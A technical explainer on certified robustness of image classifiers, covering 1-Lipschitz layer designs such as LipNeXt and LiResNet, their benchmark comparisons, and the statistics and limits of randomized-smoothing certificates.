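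In the general case, the squared length of PDv for any vector v is at most Σ_ij |PᵀP|_ij·D_ii|v_i|·D_jj|v_j|. Since ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2 and PᵀP is symmetric, this sum is at most Σ_i D_ii²v_i²·Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij, which equals Σ_i v_i², the squared length of v, by the definition of D. The square root in D is necessary, though the *Recipe* and LipNeXt papers both omit it from their printed formulas. Without it, a P equal to 0.1 times the identity would give a layer that stretches every vector tenfold.

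If the columns of P are already perpendicular, D scales each to length 1 and W is orthogonal. Training for large margins favours such matrices because they preserve the length of their inputs. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt paper reports that, in experiments, AOL layers are nearly orthogonal by the end of training. For convolutions, the overlaps can be computed directly from the kernel without a Fourier transform, and the trained layer needs the same computation as an ordinary convolution.

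### Residual layers

Deep networks usually train better with residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block x + g(x) is 1 + K. This bound is exact only if x and g(x) can change by their full amounts in the same direction. Hu and colleagues explain in their 2023 work on ImageNet that the bound is loose because directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

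If g is K-Lipschitz, the residual block x + g(x) has a Lipschitz bound of 1 + K, which can be loose. When K = 1 and the changes in x and g(x) are always perpendicular, the block stretches distances by at most √2, but the bound is 2. Over twelve such blocks, the bound grows to 4,096, while the true factor is at most 64. The bound is also loose when g(x) partly cancels x. If g(x) = −x/2, the bound is 1.5 and the true constant is 0.5.

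Their solution, the Linear ResNet (LiResNet), makes the correction a single convolution with no activation function inside:

r(x) = x + Conv(x)

The sum of the input and its convolution is a single convolution, whose kernel is the original with 1 added at the centre for each channel. The power method can therefore estimate the Lipschitz constant of the whole block, which avoids adding separate constants for the two terms. The activation functions come between the blocks. LiResNet relies on GloRo training to control the overall bound rather than fixing each constant at 1.

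LiResNet's linear block made greater depth useful. Hu and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, all with 256 channels and the same loss. Going from 6 to 18 blocks raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 65.5% to 66.6%. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 60.1% with conventional residual blocks, and the plain convolutional network, which reached 64.0% with 6 blocks, failed to train with 18.

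The convex potential layer (CPL) keeps an activation function inside the block and is still exactly 1-Lipschitz:

l(x) = x − (2/‖W‖₂²)·Wᵀσ(Wx + b)

Here σ is usually ReLU, ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm and b is a bias. Since ReLU has slope 0 or 1, the layer's Jacobian is I − 2WᵀSW/‖W‖₂², where S is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. The subtracted term has eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and the layer does not enlarge small changes to its input. In one dimension, the layer folds the number line at a point, with slope 1 on one side and −1 on the other.

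The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), named after semidefinite programming, replaces the single number ‖W‖₂² with a separate factor for each row of W:

l(x) = x − 2WᵀTσ(Wx + b), with T_ii = 1 / Σ_j (|WWᵀ|_ij·q_i/q_j)

The positive numbers q_i are learned. The factors come from the same overlap argument that AOL uses, so SLL does not need the power method. Both CPL and SLL apply two convolutions per layer, even after training.

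Sandwich layers place an activation function between two matrices and constrain all three together instead of limiting each matrix separately. The Cayley transform produces one long orthogonal matrix, which the layer splits into those two. For convolutions, the layer again does this in the frequency domain.

### Why ReLU gives way to MinMax

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it can shrink the distance between inputs because it sets negative values to zero. For example, (−1, 2) and (−2, 2) are a distance of 1 apart, but both become (0, 2). This can happen even if every linear layer is orthogonal.

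Most 1-Lipschitz networks use MinMax instead, which some papers call MaxMin. It groups the values into pairs and puts the larger value of each pair first. The two inputs above become (2, −1) and (2, −2), which are still 1 apart. MinMax only reorders values, so it preserves the length of every vector and of the gradients passing back through it. It is nonlinear because whether it swaps a pair depends on the input. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 1) both become (2, 1).

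LipNeXt uses a simpler function, β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. With β = 0.5, it is MinMax in rotated coordinates. Rotating the pair (a, b) by 45° gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first and rotating back gives the larger and the smaller of a and b. The orthogonal matrices on either side of the activation function can learn this rotation, so the two functions are equally expressive.

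In tests of LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, the choice of activation made little difference. Certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was 72.7% with MinMax, 72.9% with β = 0.5, 73.2% with β = 0.75 and 72.5% with β = 1.

A small coding error in an activation function can matter more than which function is used. Boissin and colleagues tested the Householder activation, which reflects part of its input, and found that the original version lacked a factor of 1/√2, which gave it a Lipschitz constant of √2. Ten such layers would raise the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant from 1 to 32.

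### How LipNeXt keeps its weights orthogonal

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, starts with orthogonal weight matrices, and its optimiser changes them only in ways that keep them orthogonal. It therefore doesn't need a formula to turn free parameters into orthogonal weights. During training, the weights move along the orthogonal manifold, the curved surface formed by all orthogonal matrices.

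Let X be an orthogonal weight matrix and G the gradient of the loss with respect to X. An ordinary step, X − ηG with learning rate η, would leave the surface. The matrix XᵀG splits into a symmetric part, which would stretch or shrink vectors, and a skew-symmetric part, which would only rotate them. The optimiser discards the symmetric part and keeps

A = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX)

It then updates the weights by

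X ← X·exp(−ηA)

Each training step multiplies the orthogonal weight matrix by another orthogonal matrix, so the result is also orthogonal. In two dimensions, each step rotates the weights by a small angle. LipNeXt uses a version of Adam, a standard optimiser that bases each step on running averages of past gradients.

Computing an exact matrix exponential at every step would be too slow. But LipNeXt's learning rate is about 0.001, so the matrix inside the exponential is usually small and a few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt chooses the number of terms from the Frobenius norm of the update. The series stops at the second power when the norm is below 0.05, at the third when it is below 0.25 and at the fourth when it is below 1. Larger updates use the exact exponential. SOC needs more terms because its series computes the entire weight matrix, not just a small change to it.

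For a rotation by a small angle b, stopping the series at the second power multiplies lengths by √(1 + b⁴/4). At the 0.05 threshold, this error is less than one part in a million, but it always stretches lengths, so it accumulates from step to step. At the end of each epoch, LipNeXt therefore computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and resets X to UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. The decomposition is slow to compute but happens only once per epoch. Without the reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

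LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a method that steadies training by periodically moving the weights halfway back to an earlier position. Averaging two orthogonal matrices would break orthogonality (the average of a 90° rotation to the left and one to the right is the zero matrix), so LipNeXt adds up the rotations made since the earlier position and applies half of the total. Leaving out this step reduced the same score to 72.4%.

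These updates work on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. Its matrices mix the channels at each position, and a shift operation S moves some channels by one pixel so that neighbouring positions can exchange information. One block computes

Z = σ(M·Rᵀ·S(R(X + p)) + b)

In this formula, X is the block's input, p is a learned code for each position, R and M are orthogonal matrices, b is a bias and σ is β-Abs. The matrix R determines which combinations of channels the block shifts. Pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so S only rearranges values and preserves length exactly.

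A theorem motivates the shifts. If a convolution treats each channel separately, moves one pixel at a time and wraps around at the edges, it preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift with a possible change of sign. To see why in one dimension, suppose a kernel has several nonzero entries, and the first and last are m pixels apart. To preserve distances, the kernel must have zero inner product with every shifted copy of itself. But after a shift of m pixels, only the first and last entries coincide, so the inner product equals their product, which is not zero.

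This argument requires an image at least 2k − 1 pixels wide, a condition that the published theorem omits. On an image three pixels wide, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves all distances even though it is not a simple shift. Five pixels are enough for 3×3 kernels, so this exception hardly matters in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover convolutions that mix channels, which is a more important restriction. Many of those are orthogonal without being simple shifts, as BCOP and the frequency-domain layers show.

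LipNeXt's standard setting shifts one sixteenth of the channels in each of four directions, so three quarters stay in place. Without shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, perhaps because information about where features had been was lost. Removing the position code reduced accuracy to 72.1%.

LipNeXt's main gain is training speed. On eight H100 GPUs, a LipNeXt with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt also trains stably in a 16-bit number format in which LiResNet occasionally overflowed.

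### What happens when only the layer changes

Published scores rarely isolate the effect of a layer, because papers that introduce one usually also change the network size, loss or training schedule. Prach and colleagues therefore tested seven layers with the same plain convolutional architecture, MinMax activations, loss and optimiser. They trained networks of four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and used 16 trial runs to tune the learning rate and weight decay for each configuration. Each layer trained for the same time on one A100 processor, so slower layers completed fewer epochs. The table gives each layer's best certified accuracy across the four sizes at radius 36/255 after 24 hours of training. Imagenette is a ten-label subset of ImageNet with larger pictures.

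| Layer | Work per layer at test time | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | one convolution | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | one convolution | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | Fourier transforms | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |
| CPL | two convolutions | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | Fourier transforms | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | not reported |
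| SLL | two convolutions | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| SOC | several convolutions | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |

No layer was best on every dataset. SOC led on both CIFAR datasets, LOT on Tiny-ImageNet and CPL on Imagenette. SOC and LOT led despite being slow to train. SOC took about three times as long per epoch as an ordinary convolution, and LOT took even longer. Memory was a stricter limit than training time, since the largest LOT network did not fit on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

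Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because it is accurate and needs few computing resources. They suggest SOC where computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP where speed at test time is crucial. They attribute the strong results of CPL, SLL and SOC to each layer adding a correction to its own input. SLL fits this explanation poorly, as it tied for last place on CIFAR-100.

In their *Recipe* paper, Hu and colleagues ran a narrower test, changing only the dense layers near the end of LiResNet, in which every input value connects to every output value. They kept the convolutions, training data and settings fixed. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, the Cholesky and matrix-exponential layers both reached 78.1% certified accuracy. Cayley reached 77.2%, ordinary layers with a GloRo penalty 77.0%, Sandwich 76.1%, SLL 75.6% and AOL 75.4%. Cholesky took 32.4 seconds per epoch, compared with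 51.2 for the matrix exponential.

Other changes in the same project raised certified accuracy more than the choice of formula did. Adding eight dense layers raised it by 3.4 percentage points and better use of generated data added 2.5 points, while replacing those eight layers with Cholesky layers added 1.1.

Lai and colleagues did the reverse and changed only the convolutional layers in the main part of LiResNet. Every version used their logit annealing loss and the same generated data. In the table, "Regularised" means LiResNet's own convolutions, where the loss keeps the Lipschitz constants small.

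| Convolutional layer | Number of layers | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 | CIFAR-100, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 76.4% | 52.2% | 47.6% | 26.3% |
| Cayley | 6 | 77.7% | 54.3% | 48.7% | 27.5% |
| Cholesky | 6 | 76.6% | 53.3% | 47.4% | 26.9% |
| SLL | 12 | 76.8% | 53.3% | 47.6% | 27.0% |
| SOC | 12 | 78.2% | 54.1% | 48.9% | 27.8% |
| Regularised | 12 | 78.1% | 54.2% | 48.9% | 27.6% |
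| BRO | 12 | 78.3% | 54.5% | 49.1% | 27.2% |

At radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the seven versions are within 1.9 points of one another, compared with 5.2 points in Prach and colleagues' test. BRO beats SOC by only 0.1 points, or about ten of the 10,000 test images, and SOC leads at the larger radius on CIFAR-100. The comparison is not perfectly equal, since Lai and colleagues used fewer LOT, Cayley and Cholesky layers because of memory limits, but Cayley came within 0.6 points of BRO with half as many layers.

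With accuracy this close, speed matters more when choosing a layer. In a smaller network on CIFAR-100 without generated data, BRO reached 36.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, LOT 36.1% and SOC 35.5%. LOT took 4.7 times as long to train as BRO. SOC trained slightly faster than BRO but took almost eight times as long at test time. On ImageNet, replacing regularised convolutions with BRO raised certified accuracy at the same radius from 37.1% to 37.6%.

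Network size can distort a ranking of layers, as the results for SLL show. Its largest published CIFAR model has 236 million parameters, many of them in wide dense layers, and certifies 65.8% on CIFAR-10 and 36.5% on CIFAR-100 at radius 36/255. In 2023 work on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues put SLL layers into their LiResNet design, which has 49 million parameters in its original form. The scores fell to 59.5% and 30.2%, while LiResNet's own layers reached 66.9% and 38.3%. They concluded that the large model's score came mainly from its parameter count. In Lai and colleagues' later comparison, which used generated data and a different loss, SLL trailed the best layer by only 1.5 points on each dataset.

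Size also accounts for much of LipNeXt's lead on CIFAR-10 at small radii. Without generated data, at radius 36/255, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certifies 71.2%, a BRONet with 68 million certifies 70.6%, and a LipNeXt with 256 million certifies 73.2%. Extra parameters do not explain LipNeXt's advantage at radius 108/255, where the smaller LipNeXt certifies 45.9%, the larger one 43.3% and BRONet 42.5%. The two designs also use different losses and optimisers, and no published test separates the effects of these from the effect of the shifts.

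## How does Gaussian smoothing certify by sampling?

Randomized smoothing computes the certified radius from the network's votes on noisy copies of the input. It places no restriction on the network, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network's certificate depends on restrictions on every layer. Cohen and colleagues proved the radius formula in 2019, and *RRISE* (2026) still presents that formula and sampling procedure as the standard method.

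### The smoothed classifier

Let f be the base classifier, which returns one label for any input. Let z be a noise vector whose values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g is defined by

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + z) = c)

The base classifier's most likely label under the noise is A, with probability p_A, and the runner-up is B, with probability p_B. These are exact probabilities over all possible noise, so the smoothed classifier g is a fixed function. Randomness enters only when we estimate the probabilities by sampling. The base classifier can be any function, even one that makes random choices.

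The noise is far larger than the changes that smoothing certifies. Its typical length is σ√d for an image with d colour values. At σ = 0.25, that is about 14 for CIFAR-10 and 97 for ImageNet, while the certified radii at this noise level are all below 1. Along any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only σ. An attack moves the image in one direction, so only the noise along that direction matters, and d does not appear in the formula for the radius.

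### From vote shares to a radius

Suppose there are only two labels and an attacker moves the picture x a distance r. The noisy copies of the original picture form a cloud centred on x, and those of the altered picture form a cloud of the same shape centred r away. The same base classifier labels both clouds, and we know only that it assigns label A to a share p_A of the original one. Among all classifiers with that share, the proof constructs the one for which A's share falls the most when the cloud moves.

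Let s be a point's position along the direction of the attack, measured from x. At that point, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original cloud is

exp((r·s − r²/2) / σ²)

This ratio rises with s and depends on no other property of the point. The worst case for label A is therefore that it covers exactly the points with low s, where the shifted cloud is thinnest relative to the original. Those points form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, here perpendicular to the attack.

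No other map is worse, because any region with the same share of the original cloud as the half-space has at least as large a share of the shifted cloud. The part of the region outside the half-space has the same share of the original cloud as the part of the half-space that the region leaves out. Every point outside the half-space has a higher density ratio than every point inside it, so the first part has at least as large a share of the shifted cloud as the second. This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

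The position of the boundary follows from p_A. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) = 2. For the half-space to contain a share p_A of the original cloud, its boundary must lie at s = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Seen from the centre of the shifted cloud, the boundary is closer by r, so A's share falls to

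Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

Label A keeps its majority under any attack of length r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the worst possible boundary is 0.32 away, so no shorter attack can remove A's majority. After an attack of length 0.2, A still has at least 68% of the votes.

With more than two labels, the worst map has two half-spaces on opposite sides of x. Label A covers the one that the cloud moves away from, and B covers the one it moves towards. Over a distance r, A's share can fall to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), while B's can rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two are equal when r reaches

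R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

A remains the most probable label at every distance below R. The proof still holds if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B, which makes certification from samples possible. Setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, gives the simpler radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

### Why the votes alone cannot prove more

Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is tight. For any change longer than R, some base classifier has the same p_A and p_B at x but gives the altered picture a different smoothed label. The map with two half-spaces is such a classifier. Knowing only p_A and p_B isn't enough to rule it out, so no formula based on them alone can certify a larger radius.

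Two earlier formulas gave smaller radii than the one by Cohen and colleagues. Lecuyer and colleagues based theirs on differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about one person's data. Li and colleagues later based theirs on information theory. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the certified radius is 0.55σ with Lecuyer's formula, about 1.9σ with Li's, and 2.33σ with Cohen's.

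For a linear classifier with two labels, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. The classifier's decision regions are two half-spaces, and smoothing leaves every label unchanged. For other base classifiers, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true distance. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the base classifier returns "no" on a short interval around zero and "yes" everywhere else. With σ = 1 and an interval from −0.613 to 0.613, "yes" gets 54% of the votes at the centre of the interval and more everywhere else. The smoothed classifier therefore returns "yes" for every input, so no attack can succeed, but the certified radius at the centre is only 0.1.

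Knowing more about the smoothed classifier can exclude some of the bad maps. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) also uses the length of the gradient of p_A, which measures how fast the vote share changes near x. If the map were the worst one, a single half-space, this gradient would have its maximum length. A shorter gradient rules that map out and allows a larger radius.

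The gain is greatest when the gradient is zero, but even then it is limited, because the gradient can be zero with the rival label in just two regions, one on each side of x. Their formula raises the radius from 0.25σ to about 0.68σ at p_A = 0.6, but only from 2.33σ to 2.58σ at p_A = 0.99. Their certificate is tight, so no formula could certify a larger radius from the same information. In practice the gradient must also be estimated from samples, and with their estimator the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of colour values.

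Knowing the base classifier's Lipschitz constant also allows a larger radius, because a classifier with such a constant cannot switch abruptly from one label to another at the edge of a half-space. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) derive this radius in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. The improvement is largest when the vote is close and fades as p_A approaches 1.

Ordinary networks have no useful proven Lipschitz constant. On a 110-layer network trained with noise of σ = 0.5, Delattre and colleagues found a steepest local slope of about 19, but the product of the layer constants was about 10 billion. The larger radii they report rely on the local estimates, so they don't present these radii as certificates. They use them to explain why smoothed classifiers resist attacks better than their certificates suggest. For LiResNet, the Lipschitz design described earlier,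 the local estimate was 4.8 and the product bound was 6.

### The certification procedure

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on n₀ noisy copies of the picture, usually 100, and pick the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run it on n new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes k for the candidate.
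3. Compute a lower bound p̲ that exceeds the candidate's true probability with a chance of at most α.
4. If p̲ is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p̲). Otherwise abstain.

The procedure uses one sample to choose the label and a separate sample to count its votes. If it used the same sample for both, a label could win by chance, and its vote share would be too high on average.

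A wrong guess in the first step usually leads to an abstention. Suppose the true shares of the two labels are 55% and 45%. In a sample of 100, the weaker label wins in roughly 15% of runs. It then gets about 45,000 of the 100,000 votes in the large sample, so the lower bound p̲ on its share stays below one half and the procedure abstains. The procedure can return a false certificate only if p̲ exceeds the label's true share, which happens in at most a fraction α of runs.

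The lower bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which statisticians have used since 1934. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, defines it as the smallest p for which

P(at least k votes out of n) > α

when each copy votes for the candidate with probability p. Any lower value of p would make a count as high as k too unlikely. Software computes the bound directly as a quantile of the beta distribution, Beta⁻¹(α; k, n − k + 1), a form that *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives.

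Step 4 treats all the votes that A did not receive as if they went to a single runner-up. Cohen and colleagues chose this because one runner-up usually gets most of them. When the remaining votes are spread out, this simplification gives a smaller radius or no certificate. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the two-label formula gives a radius of 0.265 and the simpler one gives 0.210. If p_A is 0.45 and p_B is 0.2, the two-label formula gives 0.09, while the simpler one gives no certificate because A has no majority.

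Using the two-label formula safely takes more statistical care because the runner-up isn't known in advance. Delattre and colleagues give a counterexample showing that it isn't enough to split α between two bounds, one for the winner and one for the apparent runner-up. The standard remedy computes a separate bound for each label at α/c, where c is the number of labels. For ImageNet, this allows each label a failure probability of only one in a million, which loosens every bound. Delattre and colleagues instead use the small first sample to merge rarely chosen labels into groups. This typically leaves three to five groups, so α is split among far fewer bounds.

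Predicting only a label, without a radius, takes far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues do this by testing whether the gap between the two highest counts could be due to chance, and abstaining if it could. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, they abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

### From a vote count to a radius

Suppose we certify a CIFAR-10 image using noise of σ = 0.25 and the usual settings of n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The base classifier's most common label for the first 100 noisy copies is "cat". It then labels 99,000 of the next 100,000 copies "cat".

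The observed share is 0.99, but the true probability could be slightly lower. If it were 0.98899, the expected count would be 98,899 with a standard deviation of 33. A count of 99,000 is about three standard deviations above that, so a count at least that high would occur about once in a thousand runs. The lower bound p̲ is therefore 0.98899. Since Φ⁻¹(0.98899) = 2.290, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.290 = 0.572. If the picture really shows a cat, it counts towards certified accuracy at radius 0.5 but not at 0.75.

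Using the observed share of 0.99 directly would have given a radius of 0.582, so the allowance for sampling error reduces the radius by only about 0.01 here. The table shows other counts at the same settings.

| Votes for the winner, out of 100,000 | Lower bound p̲ | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.953 |
| 99,999 | 0.99991 | 0.935 |
| 99,900 | 0.99865 | 0.750 |
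| 99,000 | 0.98899 | 0.572 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.316 |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.060 |
| 50,000 | below 0.5 | abstains |

Large radii depend on the last few votes. Going from 99,900 votes to 100,000 adds 0.20 to the radius, nearly as much as the 0.26 added by going from 60,000 to 90,000. The procedure needs about 50,490 votes to certify any radius.

### The ceiling on the radius

The top row of the table is the best possible result at these settings. If the true probability is p, all n copies vote for A with probability pⁿ. A unanimous vote therefore cannot rule out any p for which pⁿ is above α, and the lower bound is p̲ = α^(1/n). Whatever the picture and the base classifier, the certified radius can never exceed

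R_max = σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, α^(1/n) is 0.99993 and the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ. This limit applies even to a base classifier that gives every input the same label, although its true radius is unlimited.

In Cohen and colleagues' results, certified accuracy at each noise level declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops to zero at the maximum certifiable radius.

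| Noise level σ | Ceiling | Certified accuracy below the ceiling | Certified accuracy above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 60% at 0.25 (CIFAR-10) | 0% at 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 25% at 0.75 (CIFAR-10) | 0% at 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 29% at 1.5 (ImageNet) | 0% at 2 |
| 1 | 3.81 | 12% at 3 (ImageNet) | not reported |

A summary table in the same paper lists 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2 for σ = 0.5. This must be a misprint, because radius 2 is above the ceiling for σ = 0.5, and the paper's detailed results report the 19% for σ = 1.

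The ceiling on the certified radius rises very slowly with more samples. It is 2.46σ with 1,000 copies, 3.20σ with 10,000, 3.81σ with 100,000 and 4.35σ with a million. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes and a radius of 5σ about 24 million. For the same reason, using fewer samples reduces the radius relatively little. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) reports that cutting the number of copies from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 by around 20%, close to the 23% fall in the ceiling.

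The failure probability α affects the maximum radius even less. With 100,000 copies, the maximum is 3.91σ at α = 0.01 and 3.74σ at α = 0.0001, so reducing α a hundredfold lowers it by about 4%.

A count can take only n + 1 values, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is usually more conservative than α requires, which accounts for part of the ceiling on the certified radius. Voráček removes this excess by using one additional random number W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and proves that no other valid bound does better. After a unanimous vote, the lower bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n). At the usual number of samples, W = 0.5 raises the ceiling only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

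In practice, the only effective way to certify a larger radius is to use more noise. At the usual settings, σ must be above 0.26 to certify any picture at radius 1, above 0.52 for radius 2 and above 0.79 for radius 3. More noise also lowers the vote share needed for a given radius. To certify radius 0.5, the lower bound on that share must reach 97.7% at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1. But more noise also makes it harder for the base classifier to reach that share, even if it was trained on noisy pictures.

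### Smoothing as a Lipschitz constraint

The half-space argument also shows that smoothing is a Lipschitz method. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, prove that for any base classifier the transformed score

G_A(x) = Φ⁻¹(p_A(x))

has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Their proof looks at how fast p_A can change as the picture moves in some direction u of length 1. With f_A(x + z) equal to 1 when the base classifier returns A and 0 otherwise, the rate of change is

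E[f_A(x + z)·(u·z)] / σ²

where E stands for the average over the noise. For a given p_A, this is largest if A covers exactly the points with the highest values of u·z, which is again a half-space. The maximum rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ, where φ is the height of the normal curve. Applying Φ⁻¹ to p_A divides the rate by φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), and only 1/σ remains.

This transformation makes large radii possible. The vote share itself can change at a rate of up to 0.40/σ when it is near one half, but at no more than 0.027/σ when it is 0.99. Using the steepest rate everywhere would cap the certified radius at 1.25σ, even with p_A = 1. The transformed score has the same maximum rate of change at every vote share, so the radius can keep growing as p_A approaches 1.

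Over a distance r, G_A can fall and G_B can rise by at most r/σ each, so the gap between them closes at a rate of at most 2/σ. Dividing the gap by that rate gives Cohen and colleagues' formula for R. With two labels, the score σG_A is 1-Lipschitz and its value is the certified radius, as for a 1-Lipschitz network with a single output.

With more labels, the two methods divide the margin by slightly different constants. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the margin is divided by √2 because two scores cannot both move by the full distance. Smoothing limits each score separately, and the two opposite half-spaces let both scores move at their full rate, so the margin in σG is divided by 2.

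Brau and colleagues describe smoothing as a Lipschitz constraint imposed by convolution rather than by the network's construction. Averaging the base classifier's labels over Gaussian noise produces a function that cannot change quickly, however abruptly the original labels change. The noise level sets the Lipschitz constant, so there is no need to orthogonalise weight matrices or bound a product of layer constants.

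Smoothing cannot approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Levine and colleagues prove that smoothed scores also obey a limit on their curvature. Suppose a cone-shaped score peaks at 0.25, the value for a vote share of about 0.6, and falls at the full rate of 1/σ in every direction, reaching zero at a distance of 0.25σ. Any smoothed score close to this cone would have a peak of about the same height, where its gradient is zero. The curvature limit requires the boundary, where the score reaches zero, to be at least about 0.68σ from such a peak.

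The more practical difference is that a 1-Lipschitz network computes its margin in one pass, while the smoothed score is an average over every possible noise vector. For a neural network, this average has no usable closed formula, so sampling is the only practical way to estimate it. The ceiling of 3.81σ on the certified radius comes entirely from that estimate, since the exact radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

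## What can each certificate get wrong, and what does it cost?

A smoothing certificate can be false because of an unlucky draw of noise. A 1-Lipschitz certificate doesn't depend on random sampling, but it is false if the network's true Lipschitz constant is larger than the calculated value. Smoothing also takes far more computation, usually running the network 100,000 times per image, while a 1-Lipschitz network runs once.

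### What the failure probability covers

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, one run of their procedure on one image either abstains or returns a label and a radius within which the smoothed classifier always predicts that label. The probability is over the noise drawn in that run, so the choice of image must not depend on the noise.

At α = 0.001, each test image has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate, so the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5 for 500 ImageNet images, 10 for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 50 for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. False certificates can therefore raise the expected certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the sampling error of about 2 points from testing only 500 images.

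The guarantee is much weaker for a whole set of certificates than for a single one. If each of 500 independent runs failed with the maximum allowed probability of 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate would be 39%. With 50,000 runs, at least one would be almost certain.

The share of issued certificates that are false can exceed α, because the guarantee counts abstentions as successes. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 60 of 500 pictures (12%) at radius 3. With α = 0.001, the guarantee allows up to 0.5 false certificates on average across the 500 pictures, which is about 0.8% of the 60 issued.

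The actual failure rate is probably well below α. A run that overestimates the vote share usually does so only slightly. With σ = 0.25 and a true share of 0.99, even an overestimate so large that it occurs once in 50,000 runs gives a radius only about 0.003 above the value from the exact formula. That formula also assumes the worst possible base classifier, so the smoothed classifier's true radius is often larger, and the slightly inflated certificate may still be correct.

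### Certificates for adversarial examples

A certificate for an adversarial example can be true, so α does not limit the share of adversarial examples that get certified. In their 2023 work on ImageNet, however, Hu and colleagues treat α as a false-positive rate and describe the false positives as adversarial examples that receive certificates.

Suppose the smoothed classifier labels a picture of a cat correctly, with a certified radius of 0.3, and an attacker moves the picture a distance of 0.8 to a point the classifier labels "dog". The procedure may certify "dog" there with a radius of 0.4. If the classifier returns "dog" everywhere within that radius, the certificate is true even though the label is wrong. This could happen for every adversarial example without any statistical failure, and it can also happen with a 1-Lipschitz network.

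The certificate for "dog" would be false if its radius exceeded 0.8, because it would then cover the original picture, which the classifier labels "cat". The failure probability limits the chance of this to at most one in a thousand per run, but an attacker who can submit the same altered picture repeatedly gets a fresh draw of noise each time. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 63%.

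A smoothing certificate also describes the exact majority vote over all possible noise, which a deployed system can only estimate. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius. Such a change may bring the vote close to a tie, and the prediction procedure will then often abstain.

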